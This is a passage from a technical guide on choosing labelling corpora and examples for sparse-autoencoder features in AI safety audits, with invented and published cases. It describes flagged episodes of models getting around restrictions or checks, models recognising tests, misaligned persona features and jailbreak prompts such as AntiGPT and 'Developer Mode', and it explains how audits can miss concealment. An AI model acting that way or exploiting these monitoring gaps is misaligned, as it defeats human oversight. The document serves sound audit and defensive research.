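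This step can prevent misses. An auditor would still find a feature labelled "routine file clean-up" if it fired on the texts about concealment and not on their counterparts. But the result depends on the counterparts. The invented feature fires on 90% of concealment passages. If the counterparts describe unrelated office work, it fires on none of them, and the 90-percentage-point difference makes it look like an excellent concealment feature. If they describe routine clean-up, it fires on 90% of those too, and the difference disappears. Contrastive pairs are a small corpus, so an auditor has to choose them with the same care.

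Next, the researchers flagged a transcript for a feature if the feature's highest activation in it was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. This threshold keeps a feature that activates weakly on almost everything from flagging every transcript, but it does not check what the feature responds to.

The number of invented segments that the same rule flags depends on the calibration set. If the set resembles the agent's transcripts, the rule flags about 1,000 of the 100,000 segments. Assuming the feature fires equally strongly on concealment and clean-up, about five of those are real cases, and the rule misses the other four real cases on which the feature fired. If the set is web text, the feature fires on less than 0.1% of it, so the 99th percentile is zero and the rule flags all 1,809 segments on which the feature fired. Anthropic's description of the method doesn't specify what its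 calibration set contained.

A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline removed those in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as a model reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character mentions it. This step deals most directly with low label precision, because it uses the context in which the feature fired. In the invented case, it would probably remove the 995 harmless clean-up steps. But real concealment also involves deleting files, and if the five real cases landed in the same cluster, the audit would miss them when that cluster was removed.

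Finally, the pipeline filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the most concerning ones. These reviewers could catch a false alarm that had survived the earlier steps, but they could not recover a transcript that the threshold had excluded or that had been removed along with its cluster.

### From a feature's name to a cause

An auditor can determine what the model did by reading the transcript. The transcript is less useful for determining why, and auditors are most tempted to rely on feature names when answering that question.

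In one flagged episode, which resembles the invented example, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool. While it considered a substitute, a feature called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it represented doing so as morally wrong.

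The transcript shows the missing tool and the substitute, which is enough to support the worry about restrictions without the feature. The claim about moral wrongness, however, depends on the feature's label. The card displays the feature's top examples from a dataset, whose source the section on internals doesn't give, and these may well be about guilt. In agent transcripts, the same feature might respond to any admission that something has gone wrong, which agents often make when tools fail. Comparing how it fires across ordinary tool failures would help decide whether the label fits.

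In another episode, features related to secrecy and policy violations fired. Descriptions from an activation verbalizer, a model trained to put activations into words, suggested that the audited model considered its plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention of a check but did not show that the model thought this was wrong. An auditor who had only the feature names could easily have inferred that the model felt guilty.

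A feature's name can also suggest the wrong effect. When the researchers amplified a feature called "unsafe and risky code", the model became more likely to refuse and less likely to take the risky action. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the action and a negative judgement of it. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so an effect measured on one snapshot of the model may not hold for the next.

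OpenAI researchers have tried to find causes without starting from names. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features whose activations differ most between two models need not cause the behaviour that separates them. They instead estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular response. Let L be the model's loss on that response, which is lower when the response is more likely. Let a be the activations at one token of the prompt, ā their average over a large collection of prompts, dᵢ the direction of feature i, and g the gradient of L, which gives the effect of a small change in the activations. The attribution is

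δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((a − ā) · dᵢ).

This approximates how much the loss would rise if the component along dᵢ were set to its average. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and pushes the model towards the response. In an invented example, a feature that is 10 above average with a gradient of −0.01 scores 0.1, while one that is 2 above average with a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.6. The approximation is poor where the gradient changes quickly. The method also still involves sampling, because ā depends on which prompts are chosen.

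Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared good and bad responses to the same prompts in two models. They used 35 pairs of responses from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, and 148 from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the 100 features whose attribution differed most between good and bad responses included more that could change the behaviour than the 100 whose activation differed most. The Sonnet 4.5 audit ranked features by change in activation, so a high rank is weak evidence that a feature affected the model's behaviour.

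The same feature had the highest attribution in both cases. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% in one experiment and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the other. GPT-5 described the feature's top examples from WebText, a collection of web pages, as "long-form political argumentation", but it described the model's responses with the feature amplified as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The researchers chose the name "provocative", which also fits tokens the feature promotes, such as "outrage" and "screaming".

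An auditor with only the WebText label would probably have skipped this feature when searching for misalignment. One who found it through attribution might have concluded that political opinions were causing the bad behaviour. The label could still be accurate for WebText, where provocative writing may mostly be about politics. Amplification also pushes a feature beyond its usual range, so the amplified responses don't establish what normally activates it. Even so, this label from web text leaves out what an auditor most needs to know.

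### One name for many features

Even a correct label may not distinguish a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 features of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers.

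If n features share a label, the label leaves log₂ n bits of uncertainty about which one it refers to. McCann calculates an average of 2.85 bits over all 722 features, equivalent to an even choice among about seven features. By the same formula, the 101 features labeled "plural nouns" account for about a third of this average ((101/722) × log₂ 101 ≈ 0.93 bits).

Shared labels can hide the differences that matter when an auditor moves to another kind of text. The notes for some "plural nouns" features mention algebra, while those for others mention scientific text and code. If the auditor tests the feature that fires in algebra and finds nothing wrong, that result is weak evidence about the one that fires in code. An explanation such as "the model used its deception feature" is ambiguous for the same reason if twenty features have that label and affect the model differently.

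A label can predict a feature's firings perfectly and predict those of similar features just as well, and the usual scores do not penalise this. McCann proposes testing whether a scorer can use the label to tell texts that activate one feature from texts that activate a similar one. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5.

The collision rate may be lower elsewhere, because many of the 722 features concern grammar, and a few short phrases can describe many grammar features. McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often as human ones, but did not test this.

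### Audits without feature labels

Later in 2026 Anthropic changed its approach. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a natural language autoencoder, which produces a short description of the audited model's activations at each token. A Claude model reads a transcript with these descriptions and looks for places where they conflict with the audited model's stated reasoning or go beyond it. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the same method. In both cases people reviewed the resulting clusters.

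This method has no fixed feature labels, so it has no labelling corpus in the earlier sense, and neither card's section on internals names one. But the autoencoder also learned from some body of text, which those sections don't describe. The wording it produces may therefore carry over associations from text unlike the transcripts under review.

This may have happened in some of the published examples. In one task, the Opus 5 snapshot wrote notes for its future sessions, and the descriptions included "self-preservation". Anthropic noted that the phrasing was descriptive and did not express a wish to survive, and did not consider the behaviour concerning in itself. In the September card, the descriptions of a long emotional support conversation included "reward-model scoring example", although nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model viewed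 the exchange as a graded exercise. The description could also mean that the conversation resembled graded training data, which is a weaker claim about what the model believed.

Both audits mostly examined transcripts that other monitors had already flagged for concerning behaviour. Better descriptions cannot help with transcripts that nobody selects.

### Are labels only leads?

Defenders of current practice can reply that auditors rarely base conclusions on labels. Auditors use labels to decide where to look, then read transcripts or intervene on the model. In that case, a wrong label wastes some time, but the later checks correct the error.

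Much of the published work uses evidence besides feature labels. Anthropic relied only partly on feature names to conclude that Sonnet 4.5 increasingly recognised tests. Its evidence also included more frequent remarks in the model's output that it was being tested, and further experiments with directions derived from contrasting prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked features by attribution and tested their effects before examining the "provocative" one more closely, so a bad name would not have changed the measured effects.

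The defence works well for false alarms if someone reads enough of the flagged transcripts. For the invented feature, reading 50 of 1,809 is not enough. The reader also has to judge the transcript without relying on the label, because a label can sway people, as it did the expert in Kim and colleagues' study. An auditor who knows that the "hiding evidence" feature fired may read an ordinary deletion as concealment, so it is safer to have someone judge the segment before learning which feature flagged it.

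To check an explanation, the auditor has to change the feature's activation and measure what happens, because reading more transcripts is not enough. Even then, the result applies only to the contexts and model snapshot tested.

The defence fails when the search misses a feature, because the auditor then has no transcript to read and no experiment to run. It also fails for a claim that no worrying features appeared, because later checks examine only the features that did appear. To make that claim, an auditor needs evidence that the labels would have revealed a relevant feature in the audit population, and a good score on web text does not provide it.

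## Choosing the text to label from

Auditors can expect a label to fit an agent's transcripts only if the explainer was given similar text. The labels that come with a public SAE are often based on other kinds of text, so auditors need to choose a labelling corpus for each audit.

### From the audit question to a list of sources

The auditor should start by writing down the question, because its wording determines which text matters. "Does the agent ever delete files to hide what it has done?" points to the agent's transcripts, especially the passages around deletions, while "Is the agent deceptive?" is too general to point to any particular text. To study whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the auditor needs text from both tests and ordinary use.

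Next, the auditor specifies the population, including the model version, the inputs and outputs, and the period covered. In the invented audit, the population is 100,000 segments of one agent's transcripts. The auditor then lists the kinds of text in the population and finds a source for each. The table shows an example of such a list. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a public collection of people's conversations with various chatbots, and OR-Bench is a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

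| Kind of text | Possible source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | The answers come from other models |
| Agent transcripts with tool output | Logs from trial use | Later tasks may differ |
| Code | Public repositories | No agent instructions or error messages around it |
| Other languages | Conversations by native speakers | Scarce for small languages |
| Long contexts | Whole transcripts, uncut | Expensive to run |
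| Refusals | OR-Bench and sets of harmful requests | Language models wrote many of the requests |
| Test scenarios | Prompts from the developer's safety tests | Staged, and often alike in format |
| General web text | The SAE's training corpus | Little of anything above |

The list of text types is partly guesswork until the auditor has read some real transcripts. The auditor can write it without knowing how common each type is, but will need those frequencies to estimate a label's overall reliability.

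Finally, the auditor runs the audited model over every source and records where each feature fired and how often. Features that fired in none of the sources go on a separate list.

### The SAE's training text sets a limit

A better labelling corpus can't help if the SAE never learned a feature for the concept. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, showed how much the features an SAE learns depend on its training text. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using text from the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both had 32,768 features, 400 million training tokens and the same settings. The researchers also wrapped the Pile passages in the model's chat format.

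As a test case they used the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. To find it, they took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. An SAE's version of this direction is

r̂ = Σᵢ Δᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and Δᵢ is the difference in its average activation between harmful and harmless instructions. If the SAE has a feature for refusal, one or two terms should make up most of the sum.

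The chat SAE came much closer to this ideal. Its best single feature approximated the refusal direction better than 32 features of the Pile SAE combined. The researchers then read the strongest examples for the three features with the largest Δᵢ in each SAE.

| SAE's training text | Δᵢ | What the feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | Chat-format markers at the end of harmful requests |
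| Chat | 0.92 | The same, often for sexual content |
| Chat | −0.79 | Chat-format markers at the end of harmless requests |
| Pile | 1.18 | Chat-format markers, often at the end of the assistant's answer |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Chat-format markers at the end of harmless requests |

All six descriptions come from the same 4 million tokens of chat text, so the difference comes from the SAEs rather than the labelling text. The Pile SAE's feature closest to the refusal direction often fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the researchers interpret it as a broader feature for references to harm. They suspect that harmful text is fairly common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare, so the SAE was unlikely to learn a feature for them. An auditor who searched this SAE's labels for "refusal" would probably find nothing useful,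 whatever text the labels came from.

The training text mattered more than the model version. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile, even though the base model had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The evidence is limited to one small model, one SAE per condition and an older SAE design.

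An auditor can check for this problem before writing any labels by measuring how well the SAE reconstructs the activations on each kind of text. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) proposes reconstruction error as a warning sign for image models. In that paper, an SAE trained on three sets of images reconstructed some other sets poorly and made a classifier worse on them. But an average over all tokens can hide a specific gap. On chat text, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance in activations and the chat SAE 81%, a small difference given how differently they handled refusal.

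### The same feature after fine-tuning

Many public SAEs are trained on base models, but most audits are of models that have been trained further. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a base model's features in its chat version. They used web text to train SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied the SAEs to the chat versions.

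The SAEs still worked fairly well. The share of variance they failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chat, and by another 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model. But the features that fired were often different. The researchers gave both versions of each model the same web text and selected the tokens on which their activations differed most, roughly 13–17% of the total. On those tokens, only 10–50% of the features that fired in either version fired in both. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire.

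Refusal was again the test case. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers ranked features by how much more strongly they fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 features appeared in the top 64 of both rankings. The researchers then combined the features in each top 64 to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

| | Top 64 in the chat model | Top 64 in the base model |
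|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safety score after removing the approximation (1.0 before) | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Harmless requests refused after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

The features that drifted therefore influence refusal in the chat model. If someone labels one of them from the base model's activations, the label may not mention harmful requests, even if the corpus contains many of them. Galichin and colleagues measured activations and effects, not labels, so how often this happens is unknown. They also gave the base model plain text and the chat model its usual format, so some of the mismatch in refusal features may come from the format.

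An auditor can address both causes by collecting activations from the audited version of the model, in the format used in deployment. Documents should also stay separate. Many SAE projects join unrelated documents and cut the result into blocks of equal length, so the activations in one document can depend on the end of another. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on whole dialogues, and rated 21.1% of the features as high-quality. The figure was 7.0% for an SAE trained on blocks of pretraining text and 10.2% for one trained on blocks of the same dialogues. These results concern SAE training, but a labelling run on joined transcripts would mix contexts in the same way.

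### Labelling from the audited text itself

The most direct choice of labelling corpus is text from the population under study. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, recommends this to economists who use SAE features to analyse survey answers, warning that ready-made labels are usually poor on data unlike the SAE's training text. Carlson proposes taking the ten survey answers that activate a feature most strongly, having a language model write a label from them, and testing the label on other answers from the same survey. Writing a new label takes few examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses ten documents that activate the feature, plus ten that do not.

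The labels can be very specific to the survey. In one experiment, participants explained why another person had joined a political campaign, and some had learned that the person had first read an article about it. One feature received the label "references to the Washington Post as a cited source". The label may describe these answers perfectly, but the feature could well respond to any newspaper. That difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what the participants wrote, but it matters to a safety auditor because next month's transcripts may differ from this month's.

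An auditor who relies only on recent transcripts also sees few examples of rare behavior. In the invented audit, this leads to the label "routine file clean-up", which omits the concealment the auditor wants to find. The web corpus has few examples of the behavior common in transcripts, so the auditor needs both sources.

### Labelling from two corpora

Simply pooling the two does not work well if one is much larger. Suppose the auditor adds 1,000 transcript segments to the million web excerpts. The segments contain about 20 clean-up steps, and the feature fires on 18 of them. The pooled corpus then has 927 firings, of which 27 are on clean-up steps, so ten random examples include no clean-up step with probability

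(900/927)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If the explainer instead receives five examples from each source, it will almost certainly see both uses of the feature.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a procedure of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on bad medical advice, which made the models misbehave on unrelated questions too, and looked for the SAE features responsible. To interpret the features, they ran each original model on 500,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 500,000 from the Pile, and kept each feature's 20 strongest examples from each corpus. To label a feature, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 the top eight examples from each corpus and asked for a description and a rating of the feature's relevance to misalignment.

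Separate lists preserve examples from both corpora, even when a feature fires much more strongly on one of them. For example, the strongest examples for feature 33274 of the Llama SAE include "AntiGPT" prompts, which try to get round a model's safety training by telling it to do the opposite of what it normally would. The feature also fires on opposites and antonyms in general, and Claude's label mentions both. An explainer might have written "jailbreak attempts" if it had seen only the AntiGPT prompts, or "antonyms" if it had seen only ordinary text. Neuronpedia's pages for these features show only the examples from the Pile, so visitors see half of the evidence behind each label.

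The labels, together with the ratings and the measured effect of each feature on the model's answers, helped the researchers choose ten features from the 200 that had shifted most in each model. Removing those ten significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers. The researchers didn't compare these labels with labels from one corpus, so the study can't show how much the second corpus improved them. The two corpora also cover only part of what a deployed agent reads. LMSYS-Chat-1M consists of conversations, and the invented feature's clean-up steps would be rare or missing in both corpora.

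In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the SAE's training data. An SAE trained only on the Pile seemed to yield considerably fewer misalignment-related features than SAEs trained partly or wholly on chat. They call this an initial result that needs more checking, but it agrees with what Kissane and colleagues found.

### An SAE adapted to safety text

When an SAE reconstructs the audited text poorly, the auditor can continue training it on more suitable text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, using a public SAE of 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B. Their main aim was to select a small set of examples for safety training.

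Their ranking of the original SAE's features shows why auditors should be careful with the public labels. They scored each feature by how much more often it fired on TRIDENT-Edge, a set of harmful prompts, than on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Most of the top 50 features have labels about subjects such as torture, weapons and sexual offences, but number 23 is labelled "words related to pedicure and related beauty treatments". The harmful prompts probably weren't often about nail care. Perhaps the feature responds to the letters "ped", which also begin "pedophilia", a subject of the sixth feature on the list. If so, the label was reasonable for the web corpus it came from, but it would lead a safety auditor to skip a relevant feature.

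To adapt the SAE, the researchers collected 327 million tokens of safety text from 51 public sources, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful. They mixed in the same amount of general text. Training raised the share of variance the SAE explained from 73.0% to 84.3% on held-out safety text, and from 75.6% to 76.0% on general text. When the researchers scored the features again, the safety set now included features for money laundering, stalking and prompts that tell a model to enter "Developer Mode".

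Adaptation makes the old labels unreliable. The average cosine similarity between a feature's direction before and after training was 0.73, and the researchers warn that a feature's meaning may change. They therefore wrote new labels from each feature's strongest examples in 20 million tokens of the training mixture. Half of that mixture is safety text, a far higher share than most models process in use. A feature for polite requests could easily have ten harmful requests as its strongest examples and receive an alarming label.

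The adapted SAE also brought only modest gains in the task the researchers built it for. When they used it to choose the safety training examples, the combined score for safety and helpfulness rose from 87.1 to 88.0 on one model and fell from 82.3 to 79.4 on the other. In three jailbreak tests on each model, three of the six scores improved and three got worse. The researchers concluded that a public, general-purpose SAE was good enough for their purpose. An auditor with limited time may get more from relabelling an existing SAE on suitable text than from training a new one.

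### Features that generalise beyond their training text

The choice of text may matter less than this suggests. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on text without images and without any conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format that the model used. Many features still responded to both. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language they tried. A feature for software backdoors also fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

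Other features fired on both abstract discussion and concrete cases. One fired on discussions of security vulnerabilities and on code that contained such vulnerabilities. Templeton and colleagues therefore hoped that an SAE trained on discussions of a safety problem would also catch real instances of it. They called these observations "very preliminary" and cautioned against inferring too much from them.

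Generalisation of this kind helps feature sensitivity much more than label precision, because a feature that generalises more widely needs a label that covers more kinds of text. The invented feature fires on the agent's real attempts at concealment as reliably as on web passages about hiding evidence. But it also fires on clean-up steps, so the label "hiding evidence" is still wrong for nearly all of its firings in the transcripts. A label written from text about software backdoors would likewise leave out the hidden cameras.

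In the SAE's training text, one of Templeton and colleagues' features fires on the names of speakers in written dialogue, such as "Host:" and "Secretary:". In conversations with Claude, it seems to help maintain the assistant persona. When the researchers set it to a strongly negative value and asked Claude who it was, the model answered that it was a person. "Speaker names in dialogue" would be a fair label for the web text, but it would omit the feature's apparent role in maintaining the persona.

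Some features for Python code generalised to Java but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. The researchers chose their example features because they were interesting, so the examples can't show how often features generalise broadly.

### How much text is enough

If a fraction p of samples are of some rare kind, the probability that n independent samples include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

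n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

when p is small. A behaviour that occurs once in a million samples therefore requires about 3 million samples. At 256 tokens each, this is 768 million tokens, about 77 times as much text as Paulo and colleagues used for labelling.

The rule also works in reverse, giving a way to estimate from the size of a corpus how rare a kind of text can be before the corpus is likely to miss it.

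| Labelling corpus | Samples | Rarest kind it includes with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 24,576 | 1 in 8,200 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 36,864 | 1 in 12,300 |
| Paulo and colleagues' RedPajama sample | 39,063 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Chat half of the persona study | 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume independent samples. A thousand segments from one long session may all involve the same task, and they provide much less variety than one segment from each of a thousand sessions.

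A single example may not be enough for the explainer, since its instructions allow it to ignore uninformative examples. An auditor needs about 9.2/p samples for a 95% chance of getting at least five examples, about three times as many as for at least one.

In the invented audit, the amount of text the auditor needs depends heavily on its source. Clean-up steps make up 1 in 100,000 web excerpts, so the auditor would need about 300,000 excerpts to be reasonably sure of finding one. They make up 1 in 50 segments of the agent's transcripts, so 150 segments are enough. Concealment makes up 1 in 10,000 transcript segments, so the auditor would need 30,000 segments to be reasonably sure of finding an example, but 30,000 web excerpts contain about 30 passages about concealment.

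### Features that never fire

Many features never fire, even on a varied corpus. In the SAE that Li, Yu and colleagues started from, about 28% of the features never fired on Alpaca, 41% never fired on TRIDENT-Edge and 50% never fired on OR-Bench. An auditor can't confirm or correct a feature's label using text on which the feature never fires. If a feature fires only a few times, the auditor can label it but will have too few examples left to test the label.

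Carlson recommends dropping silent features from the analysis, which is sensible when the aim is to learn what a fixed set of survey answers contains. But as Carlson notes, some features that are silent in a sample may not be silent in the population. A safety auditor should keep a list of the silent features, because any that are active outside the sample could matter to the audit.

By the 3/p rule, a feature that does not fire in n independent samples has a firing rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens, which was the case for about 65% of the features in their largest SAE. If tokens were independent, such a feature could still fire on up to about 3 tokens in 10 million, or up to 300 times a day on a service that processes a billion tokens a day. The limit also applies only to text like the sample,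 so a feature that does not fire on web pages may still fire in every tool call.

### Synthetic and red-team text

Finding behaviour that occurs once in a million samples can take 3 million real transcripts, which may not exist or which the developer may not be allowed to share. Auditors can instead have people or language models write examples of the behaviour, or use text from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A few hundred such texts can contain more examples of the behaviour than years of logs.

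Written cases are risky to label from because they can share a style as well as a subject. Li, Yu and colleagues noticed that their safety data often involves someone playing an academic role. One 212-word prompt opens with a self-described expert in machine learning, who then requests an algorithm for justifying violent protests. Because such roles are common in the data, "roles and positions within academia and research" came 22nd in their ranking of features by how much more often they fire on harmful prompts. An explainer that received only such prompts might label this feature "harmful requests", although it would also fire on a professor's biography.

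Real red-team text has its own stylistic patterns. In the persona study, Claude described one feature as detecting the casual tone of AI responses that pretend to have no safety constraints. If chatbots in LMSYS-Chat-1M rarely speak casually except in jailbreaks, we can't tell from the examples whether the feature responds to the jailbreak or only to the tone. Adding ordinary casual conversation from the same kind of assistant would help distinguish the two.

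Templeton and colleagues found it hard to generate unbiased text about a concept when they tried to measure how reliably features fire on text that matches their labels. Using several writers or language models reduces the influence of any one style. Starting from a real transcript and changing only the steps that make it a case of concealment is also safer, because the tool output, error messages and formatting stay as they were in the original. Including a harmless version by the same writer lets the explainer distinguish the subject from the writer's style.

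The auditor also chooses how many cases to write, so their number doesn't reflect how often concealment occurs in real transcripts. Suppose the auditor adds 500 written cases of concealment to the 1,000 real segments. The feature fires on 450 of these cases and on the 18 real clean-up steps, so the label "hiding evidence" appears to have a precision of 450/468, or 96%. Its precision in the agent's transcripts is still 0.5%. The explainer can learn from the written cases, but the auditor has to leave them out when estimating how often the label is right.

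## Choosing which examples the labelling model sees

After choosing a corpus, the auditor must decide which of a feature's firings to show the explainer. The invented feature fires on 909 of the million web excerpts, and many real features fire far more often, but explainers usually get between 10 and 100 examples. Two auditors with the same model, SAE and corpus can therefore get different labels if they choose different examples.

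### Rules for drawing activating examples

The oldest method is to choose the examples that activate the feature most strongly. OpenAI did this in 2023, and van der Ben and colleagues still do. Random sampling gives every activation the same chance of being chosen, regardless of strength. Quantile sampling sorts the activations by strength, divides them into groups of equal size, such as quartiles or deciles, and takes the same number from each.

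Very strong activations are rare, so random and quantile samples contain few of them. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, wanted more of them without ignoring the rest. They work with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate what a layer computes. Their method, inverse-frequency sampling, divides a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and gives each activation in bin b the weight

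w = 1 / n_b^0.9,

where n_b is the number of activations in that bin. They then draw 100 activations without replacement, with probabilities proportional to these weights. A bin's total weight is n_b × n_b^−0.9 = n_b^0.1, so a bin with 1,000 times as many activations as another is only about twice as likely to supply the first draw. The paper describes the bins as quantiles, but the weights make a difference only if some bins hold more activations than others.

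Other projects combine selection rules. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines the strongest examples with a quantile sample. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) sorts whole documents by the feature's highest activation in each and adds a group in which the feature never fires.

| Project | Examples per feature | How the researchers draw them |
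|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 | Across the whole range of activations |
| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | 100 | Inverse-frequency sampling from 20 bins |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Up to 10 | Strongest activations |
| Dugan and colleagues | 10 documents | Across quantile bins, plus inactive documents |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | Five from each of four quantiles |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 30 | Up to ten strongest, plus five from each quartile |

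### Narrow labels and vague labels

Paulo and colleagues ran the main comparison of these rules. They had Llama 3.1 70B label more than 500 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, using top, random or quantile examples. They tested every label on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. The table gives median scores. For the embedding score, a small model turns the label and the excerpts into vectors and ranks the excerpts by similarity to the label.

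| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Labels based on top examples score worst on fuzzing and detection and best on the embedding score. The gaps are small compared with the differences between features. With quantile sampling, the middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.69 to 0.87. The test also favours labels based on broad samples, since 90 of the 100 activating excerpts come from outside the top decile. If the researchers had tested only on the strongest activations, as some evaluations do, they would have missed the weakness of labels based on top examples.

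Labels written from top examples were better for ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but worse for identifying text that activates it weakly. For example, the explainer saw the top examples for one feature and wrote a label about buffers (things that separate or protect). When it was given examples from the whole activation range instead, its label also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. This broader label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one.

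Top examples worked better, however, for a feature for food, especially leftovers. The label based on them described the feature clearly and scored 0.89 on both tests. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Paulo and colleagues warn that sampling from deciles can make labels too broad. But both of their worked cases compare top examples with draws from the whole range, and labels from quantile sampling have slightly higher medians than labels from random sampling. The warning seems to apply to some features rather than to the average one.

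The number of examples matters about as much as the rule for choosing them. The median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 with 10 examples to 0.76 with 40, then fell to 0.75 with 60.

### Weak firings and extreme ones

Weak activations can improve a label or make it vaguer, depending on whether they show a real second use of the feature or just noise. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a feature's strongest activations usually have a clear focus and its weaker ones are noisier. One feature that seems to be about space shuttles also fires on "shuttle" in a passage unrelated to space, and on "enterprise" where the text means the aircraft carrier. An explainer that receives many such examples may write a vague label that doesn't mention space shuttles. But "Buffy" seems to be a real second use of the buffer feature, and an explainer can't easily tell such cases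 from noise using only a few excerpts.

Showing the labelling model only the strongest activations can also make its labels less accurate. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) drew example images at random from above a cut-off in the activation distribution, varied the cut-off, and measured how well a model could use the resulting label to predict activations on other images. They report F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that are real with the share of real activations that the model predicts. With GPT-4.1, the best cut-off was the 80th percentile for computer-generated faces (F1 of 65.0%), the 40th for tissue slides (69.9%) and the 50th for satellite images (71.2%). Using only the most extreme images reduced the scores to 63.6% for tissue slides and 65.0% for satellite images. The researchers explain that a feature for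 pale staining may activate most strongly on an empty slide, which is pale but shows no tissue.

An auditor can have the labelling model write two labels for each feature, one from the strongest activating examples and one from examples across the whole activation range. If the labels agree, the choice of examples hardly matters for that feature. If they disagree, the auditor can still use the label from the strongest examples, but only for activations as strong as those.

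### Strength is a poor guide to the kind of text

Quantile sampling is a form of stratified sampling, so it may look like a cure for the bias in the invented example. It isn't. Suppose the explainer receives 20 of the 909 web firings, five from each quartile, and the feature fires equally strongly on concealment and on clean-up. About 1% of each quartile then consists of clean-up steps, and the probability that all 20 examples are about hiding evidence is

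(900/909)²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The result barely changes if clean-up steps produce only weak activations. All nine would then lie in the lowest quartile, where they make up 4% of the 227 firings, and the five draws from that quartile would miss them all with probability 0.96⁵, again about 0.82. This is because drawing equally from equal-sized groups gives every firing the same chance of selection, as random sampling does. Quantile sampling guarantees a spread of strengths but doesn't make a rare kind of text more likely to appear, which may be why the random and quantile labels scored so similarly in Paulo and colleagues' test.

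Inverse-frequency sampling can help only if the rare kind of text activates the feature at an unusual strength. If one bin held only the nine clean-up steps and another held the 900 concealment passages, about six of 20 examples would be clean-up steps. If both kinds activated the feature equally strongly, they would share bins and the weights would make no difference.

Using only the top examples can produce the opposite error. If the nine clean-up steps happened to be the strongest firings, they would fill nine of the top ten places, and the explainer would probably label the feature "routine file clean-up", even though 99% of its firings in the corpus are about hiding evidence.

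### Strata by source or kind of text

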